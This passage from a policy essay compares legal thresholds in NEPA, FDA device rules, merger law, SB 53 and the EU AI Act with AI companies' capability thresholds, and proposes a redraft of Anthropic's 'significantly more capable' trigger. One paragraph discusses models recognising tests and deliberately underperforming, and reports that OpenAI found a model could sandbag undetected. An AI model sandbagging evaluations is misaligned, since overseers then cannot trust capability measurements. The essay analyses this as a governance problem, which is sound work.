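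NEPA shows the same distortion on a large scale. Full impact statements make up less than 1% of environmental reviews but 42% of the challenges in the Breakthrough Institute's study of appeals. Shorter environmental assessments make up about 5% of reviews and 36% of challenges. *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (1990), which compared published and unpublished employment discrimination cases, calls it "hazardous" to draw larger conclusions from appeals alone. Including trial-court decisions helps only partly. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025) criticises a study that included them for missing cases, because it used only the decisions reported in one legal database.

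Selection effects both support and weaken the prediction that first decisions stand. Decisions that nobody challenges stand by default, whether or not they are right. But one challenge in 450 is far too low a rate to expect for a leading AI model. The Smokey Wire's *High Litigation Rates for Energy Projects* (2023) quotes researchers who object to dividing roughly 100 lawsuits a year by tens of thousands of federal actions, because the resulting rate is a poor guide to litigation over major infrastructure. A threshold decision about a leading model resembles a new pipeline more than a new sign in a national park. Critics had accused OpenAI of breaking California's law at least three times within nine months of its taking effect.

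Case selection also weakens the prediction about the written record. If a project would obviously do great damage, the agency usually writes the full study and nobody has to sue for one. The cases that reach a judge have arguable facts, so the quality of the agency's explanation decides them. An AI model plainly over a threshold might produce no dispute about paperwork.

Comparing win rates over time is safer than relying on the rate at a single moment. Klerman and Lee argue, contrary to Priest and Klein, that changes in win rates can reveal changes in the law. This supports treating the rise in agencies' win rate after *Seven County* as a real change in judicial review, especially since most of the appeals decided in 2025 must have begun before the ruling, so the parties could not have considered it when choosing to appeal. The rate may fall again as lawyers adapt. WilmerHale expects opponents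 of projects to turn to other statutes, such as the Endangered Species Act. California made a comparable choice when it sued OpenAI under the state's older consumer and nuisance laws.

### Five differences between the law and AI policies

**AI companies write, apply and amend their own policies.** A federal agency can rewrite its procedures but not the statute, while an AI company can rewrite its entire policy. GovAI describes how Anthropic broadened the exception that lets it loosen its restrictions. The 2023 policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing recklessly towards catastrophe. The next version allowed it if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

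One critic, replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, wrote that a company has not committed to a pause "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Another reader said that dropping the pause broke a meaningful promise, and Karnofsky replied that he would have expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally. Even if he is right about what Anthropic intended, outsiders who relied on the pause had no way to hold the company to it.

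AI companies can amend their own policies, which strengthens the predictions that first decisions stand and that large shifts come from rewriting the rules. It weakens the prediction that deciders stay below thresholds that trigger burdensome requirements, because a company can ease those requirements instead. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have defined its higher safeguards so that compliance was easy, but said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Removing a promise also leaves challengers with less to enforce. Carlton Fields, a law firm, found that the challengers in all of the first 17 NEPA rulings after *Seven County* had relied on regulations, and it expects challengers to struggle now that the government-wide regulations are gone. California requires a company to justify a material change to its framework but does not forbid the change.

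**There is little precedent for AI thresholds.** Investors' lawyers can look up fifty years of decisions on what is material, while AI companies have only a handful of their own decisions and none from a court. The lack of precedent weakens the prediction about numbers and examples, since examples accumulate only as people decide cases. For costly lines, Calfee and Craswell's reasoning implies that a company unsure how a court would read "hardened" might take extra care or gamble, depending on how much the extra care would reduce its chance of losing.

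**Capabilities change within months.** A typical NEPA lawsuit lasts nearly two years, while OpenAI gave its first Critical rating for cyberattack seven months after its first High one. A court could easily rule on a decision about a model after the developer has replaced that model, so speed strengthens the prediction that first decisions stand. It weakens the prediction about informal numbers, because they go out of date too quickly, and the prediction about rewritten text, because more models cross a threshold every year even if nobody edits it.

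**Models may recognise tests.** An AI model might do worse on a test because it recognises it as one, whereas a planned road will not carry less traffic because an inspector is counting. In 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* listed deliberate underperformance among the risks that OpenAI was still learning to measure. In 2026, OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected when instructed to. If neither the company nor its critics can be sure what a model can do, they will argue even more about whether the company's reasoning was sound, which strengthens the prediction about the written record. The same doubt could lead a cautious company to declare early that a threshold had been crossed, even if doing so had drawbacks.

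**Some harms cannot be compensated afterwards.** A company that misleads investors can repay them, at least in principle. No company could repay the victims of a pandemic. Suppose that a firm worth 100 has a 0.1% chance of causing harm worth 10,000. The expected harm is 10, so a precaution costing 5 that prevented it would be well worth it for society. But the owners can lose only what the firm is worth, so their own expected loss is

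0.001 × 100 = 0.1,

and on financial grounds they would refuse to pay even 1. This strengthens the prediction that deciders stay below costly lines, because the largest harms count for least in *L*. Fear of the harm itself pulls the other way. An executive who overstates profits does not expect to die of it, but the people who decide whether a model can help to make a biological weapon would have to live through the resulting epidemic along with everyone else.

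## Would more precise thresholds work better?

If companies tend to stay below thresholds that are burdensome to cross, and vague wording makes this easier, an obvious remedy is to use a number. California's SB 53 does this by covering models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that most of the models it had released that year were trained with fewer.

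### The case for measurable triggers

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that grades AI companies on risk management, lowered Anthropic's grade when the company revised its policy in October 2024. Its post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy Update Makes a Step Backwards* (2024) objected mainly that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with qualitative descriptions. Outsiders can check whether a company has kept a precise promise, but if the promise is qualitative they have to trust the company's interpretation, even when a strict reading would mean an expensive delay.

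The 2023 policy was less precise than this criticism suggests, because it fixed when to test and how large a safety margin to leave, but not what the tests should contain. In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one reader complained that under the new policy employees would design tests "on the fly", and a chief executive with a huge incentive to deploy would judge the results. Another replied that the old policy had not specified any test in full detail either.

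In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attacks the 2026 rewrite more broadly. The rewrite recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not cause various catastrophes. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic judges the strength of its own argument, and that a company can always convince itself if a release matters enough. Even readers who trust Anthropic may not want OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI to judge their own arguments. He concedes that if a government judged them instead, it could use that power as leverage over companies. Until someone finds a process that people can trust, he wants more concrete requirements.

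### The case against promising too early

Karnofsky argues that a binding promise helps only if the people who made it predicted the future well, and that otherwise it pushes people towards the wrong work. Anthropic's 2023 policy gave high priority to preventing the theft of model weights, and the company worked hard to limit how much data could leave its network. Karnofsky worries that it neglected duller security work that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. He also says that staff who find a requirement unreasonable tend to follow its wording but ignore its purpose.

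But he credits the old policy with one clear success. Anthropic made it much harder to trick its models into helping with weapons, and he believes the company would not have done so without a public goal. He concludes that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The next security level, which people generally took to mean stopping state-backed thieves, seemed so far out of reach that it created little urgency.

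GovAI's analysts partly agree. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise to pause and fall behind its rivals, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third, because the second would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. But they complained that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". They suggested firm promises it could still have made, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

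These suggestions weaken the case against precision. A company can promise to assign a certain number of staff or obtain a signature without predicting what models will be able to do in three years. Karnofsky's argument is a good reason not to specify safeguards years in advance, but it doesn't justify vague terms when the duty is only to publish an analysis.

However, people can still disagree about whether a numerical threshold has been met. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" its threshold of doubled progress, while Cotra thought it already had. Outsiders could not tell who was right because Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its October assessment.

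### California's line at 10<sup>26</sup>

SB 53 counts the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A developer therefore can't avoid the law by splitting training into stages. Suppose that it uses 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on the first run and 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> on each of two later rounds. The total is

(7 + 2 + 2) × 10<sup>25</sup> = 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>,

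which is over the line, although no single stage is. Even this precise rule contains the word "material". It also does not say how to count the computation behind a larger model whose outputs a developer uses to train a smaller one.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed the company's figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). LessWrong user backslashN relays a clarification in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so Anthropic seems to count operations much as California does.

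If so, most of these models are not "frontier models" under SB 53. Anthropic does not have to cover them in the framework the law makes it publish, or give California a risk summary when it releases them. Anthropic probably still has duties under the law, because training one model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations makes it a frontier developer. Another LessWrong user, replying to backslashN, thought that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, might well have used more than that. But a company that kept every model just below the threshold would escape the law, however capable its models were. Anthropic's vague threshold for weapons help doesn't have this gap, because it applies regardless of how much computation went into a model.

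Outsiders also had little idea which side of the line the models were on. On 30 November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, criticised a proposed federal threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he associated the leading models with roughly 10<sup>27</sup>, about 100 times the threshold. Four days later, Kaplan's figures implied that most of Anthropic's 2026 models exceeded the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten.

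Sacks also argued in October that a bill Anthropic had drafted with this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. He may be right even if he overestimated the leading models, because computing gets cheaper and start-ups will be able to afford more. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> already misses capable models, but one set at 10<sup>25</sup> may later cover many ordinary ones. The draft bill reduces this problem by using a different test for its harshest consequence. It would block only models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

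### How a proxy stops tracking its purpose

The Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, calls this kind of failure *The Governance Misspecification Problem*. Lawmakers often can't measure what they care about, so they regulate a proxy that is easier to measure. The rule is misspecified when the proxy no longer serves its purpose, because of careless drafting or because the technology has changed. The institute gives several examples:

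| Law | Proxy | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | nuclear weapons placed "in orbit" | the Soviet Union developed missiles that came down before completing an orbit |
| US law on home music copying, 1992 | "digital audio recording devices" | the definition left out copies from computer hard drives, so MP3 players escaped |
| Nevada law on driverless cars, 2011 | cars that use AI to drive without active human intervention | it also covered ordinary cars with automatic collision avoidance |

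The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the US limit on exporting supercomputers. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. It had to raise the limit repeatedly as ordinary computers improved, and by the end of 2000 it was 85 billion, about 436 times as high. By then buyers could also link many cheap computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. The government kept using the measure until 2006, although it had almost no remaining connection to national security.

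Better algorithms wear down an AI compute threshold in a similar way. Suppose that they become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's own example of normal progress. A capability that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations at the end of 2023 would take only

10<sup>26</sup> / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>

three years later. The institute predicted that any compute threshold would soon cover both too much and too little.

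A vaguely worded rule can still cover the wrong cases. A US law against accessing a computer "without authorization" was so broad that, read literally, it criminalized sharing a password with a partner. Prosecutors brought several cases over breaches of website terms or workplace rules before courts narrowed the law's scope.

The institute recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, so that judges can use it to interpret the proxy, and reviewing and updating the rule often. US officials have shown that fast updates are possible. After they restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips that complied. A year later the Commerce Department banned those too, with less than a week's notice. California's process is slower. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions, but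 changing them will still take a new law.

Replacing computation with another number would not remove the problem. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected that loss does not measure what models learn later, through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, so a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the weaker model, scoring 137 on Anthropic's capability index against 149 for o3.

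According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also thought that developers could game the measure with almost no drawback, by changing training to make the loss look worse while keeping the model just as capable. A limit on loss alone might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. He would track loss together with finished models' capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

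### Numbers and defaults that shift the burden

A number need not decide the question. It can create a presumption that the threshold has been crossed and leave the company to prove otherwise. US merger law works this way. It forbids mergers that may "substantially" lessen competition, and regulators use a concentration index, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares, to give the word some content. Their 2023 guidelines presume harm if a merger raises the index by more than 100 to a level above 1,800. If firms with 20% and 10% of such a market merge, the index rises by

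30² − (20² + 10²) = 400,

and the firms have to show why the merger is nevertheless harmless.

The EU's AI Act applies the same device to computation. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the Act presumes that the model has the capabilities that bring extra duties. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can decide that a model below the threshold has those capabilities. This handles mistakes in both directions better than SB 53 does. But it needs a regulator with enough staff to hear the arguments, and large companies can better afford to make them. A developer can also stay just below the threshold and hope that the Commission doesn't notice.

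The law can also set no number and apply the duty to everyone who cannot show that they are below the threshold. In US device law, a new kind of device with no equivalent on the market starts in the highest-risk class, and its maker has to persuade the FDA to move it down. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar voluntarily when they applied safeguards to models whose danger they could not rule out. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield 2026) proposes a similar approach for limits on the computation that companies use to make AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI, and they note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does.

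Such a default makes doubt count against the company, so the company gains nothing by running weak tests. But as models improve, it gets harder to prove that they are below a threshold. One LessWrong post is titled *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, for METR) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If no company can prove that its model is below the threshold, the duty applies to every new model, whether dangerous or harmless. That is tolerable when the duty is to filter weapons questions, but not when it is to pause. A company could also evade the default by choosing a measure of "below" that is easy to satisfy.

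### Examples and outside deciders

Regulators can keep a vague word but leave less room for argument about it by publishing examples, as the FDA does with its lists of devices. For AI, the most useful examples would be past decisions. A company could publish a model's main test results, what it decided and why, and later models would be judged by comparison with that case. The US tax authority similarly publishes its rulings for individual taxpayers, with identifying details removed, though other taxpayers cannot cite them as precedent.

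AI companies would have to leave anything that could help a weapons maker or a competitor out of their examples, and an example might be out of date within months. A company that wanted to avoid a precedent could point to any difference between two models, but it would have to say what the difference was, and critics could then ask whether it matters.

Having an outsider make the decision addresses the conflict of interest directly, as when the FDA overrules a sponsor and a review board on a device study. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it says it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the pace of research, but the plan does not let them decide whether a threshold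 has been crossed.

Karnofsky writes that impartial reviewers are hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and may become major donors to them. A company could also withhold inconvenient information or choose a lenient evaluator, as a device sponsor can choose its review board. Redactions matter less for a decider than for a critic, because a decider needs to see the evidence but not to publish it. METR was able to state its main conclusions about Anthropic's research even though the company kept much of the evidence secret.

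### Changes approved in advance

Precise promises about AI go out of date because AI systems keep changing, and the FDA has a procedure for medical devices with the same problem. Normally, the maker of a device needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the maker to submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. For software that uses AI, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will test and introduce each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

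Suppose a company sells software that finds tumours in scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners if the new version finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of test cases. A version that found only 93% would fall outside the plan, and so would a change that made the software recommend treatment.

An AI developer's policy could include a similar plan for replacing its tests. For example, the developer could commit to switching to a named harder biology test once models score above 90% on the current one, without relaxing the threshold. This answers much of Karnofsky's objection to setting precise thresholds early, since the commitment includes a way to update the test. A plan could also allow minor model updates without a full new assessment.

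But somebody has to review the plan, and no US agency has that role for frontier models. The FDA can also limit a plan to changes that keep a device within its intended use. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so a developer could write a plan broad enough to cover almost any change. Even a plan for small updates could allow a large gain in capability as the updates add up.

### Working back from tolerable risk

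*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies decide how much risk is tolerable and use that level to help set capability thresholds, which would then guide most decisions. US nuclear regulation has a similar structure. Its safety goals limit how much a reactor may add to its neighbours' risk of death. Because deaths from reactor accidents are too rare to measure directly, the regulator's staff also use a working figure of one core damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

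For AI, let *R* be the largest tolerable increase in the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, and *N* the number of serious attempts a year. If *R* is small, each attempt's chance of success may rise by at most about *R*/*N*. With an invented *R* of 0.1% and ten attempts a year, the limit is

0.001 / 10 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

If there were 100 attempts, the limit would be ten times lower. Nobody knows *N* well, and a company that wanted a lenient threshold could choose a low estimate. Testing would also be hard, because showing with 95% confidence that novices with a model succeed less than 0.01% of the time would take about 3 / 0.0001 = 30,000 participants and no successes. The large laboratory trial published in 2026 had 153. The method can't produce a reliable number from unreliable inputs. Its main benefit is that the company has to publish its assumptions, which outsiders can dispute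 one by one.

### Redrafting "significantly more capable"

Under Anthropic's policy, the company must publish a new risk analysis between its regular reports if it determines that a newly released model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. A redraft could combine a rebuttable number with an outside decider:

> Anthropic will presume that a new model is significantly more capable if it scores at least five points above every model in the latest full risk report, on a capability index that an outside evaluator runs. Anthropic may rebut the presumption only by giving the evaluator its reasons and full test results before release, and only if the evaluator agrees in writing. Anthropic or the evaluator may also find a model significantly more capable after a smaller gain.

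Radar Digital reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on its index, with almost the same pretraining loss. If the latest report had covered only 3.5, 3.7 would have triggered the rule by gaining ten points, but 3.6, which gained three, would not have. Neither would have triggered a limit based on loss. Comparing each model with the last full report also prevents a series of four-point gains from going unnoticed, because the second would bring the total to eight.

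Five points is a guess, and Anthropic would need to check it against more of its past models. The average score could also rise only slightly while one dangerous skill improved sharply, which is why the last sentence lets either party act on a smaller gain. The evaluator would have to test the model that customers will use, with the same tools, so that the company couldn't submit a weakened version. If a harmless model triggered the rule, Anthropic would only have to publish an extra analysis. A six-month delay would give the company far more reason to dispute the index or look for a friendlier evaluator.
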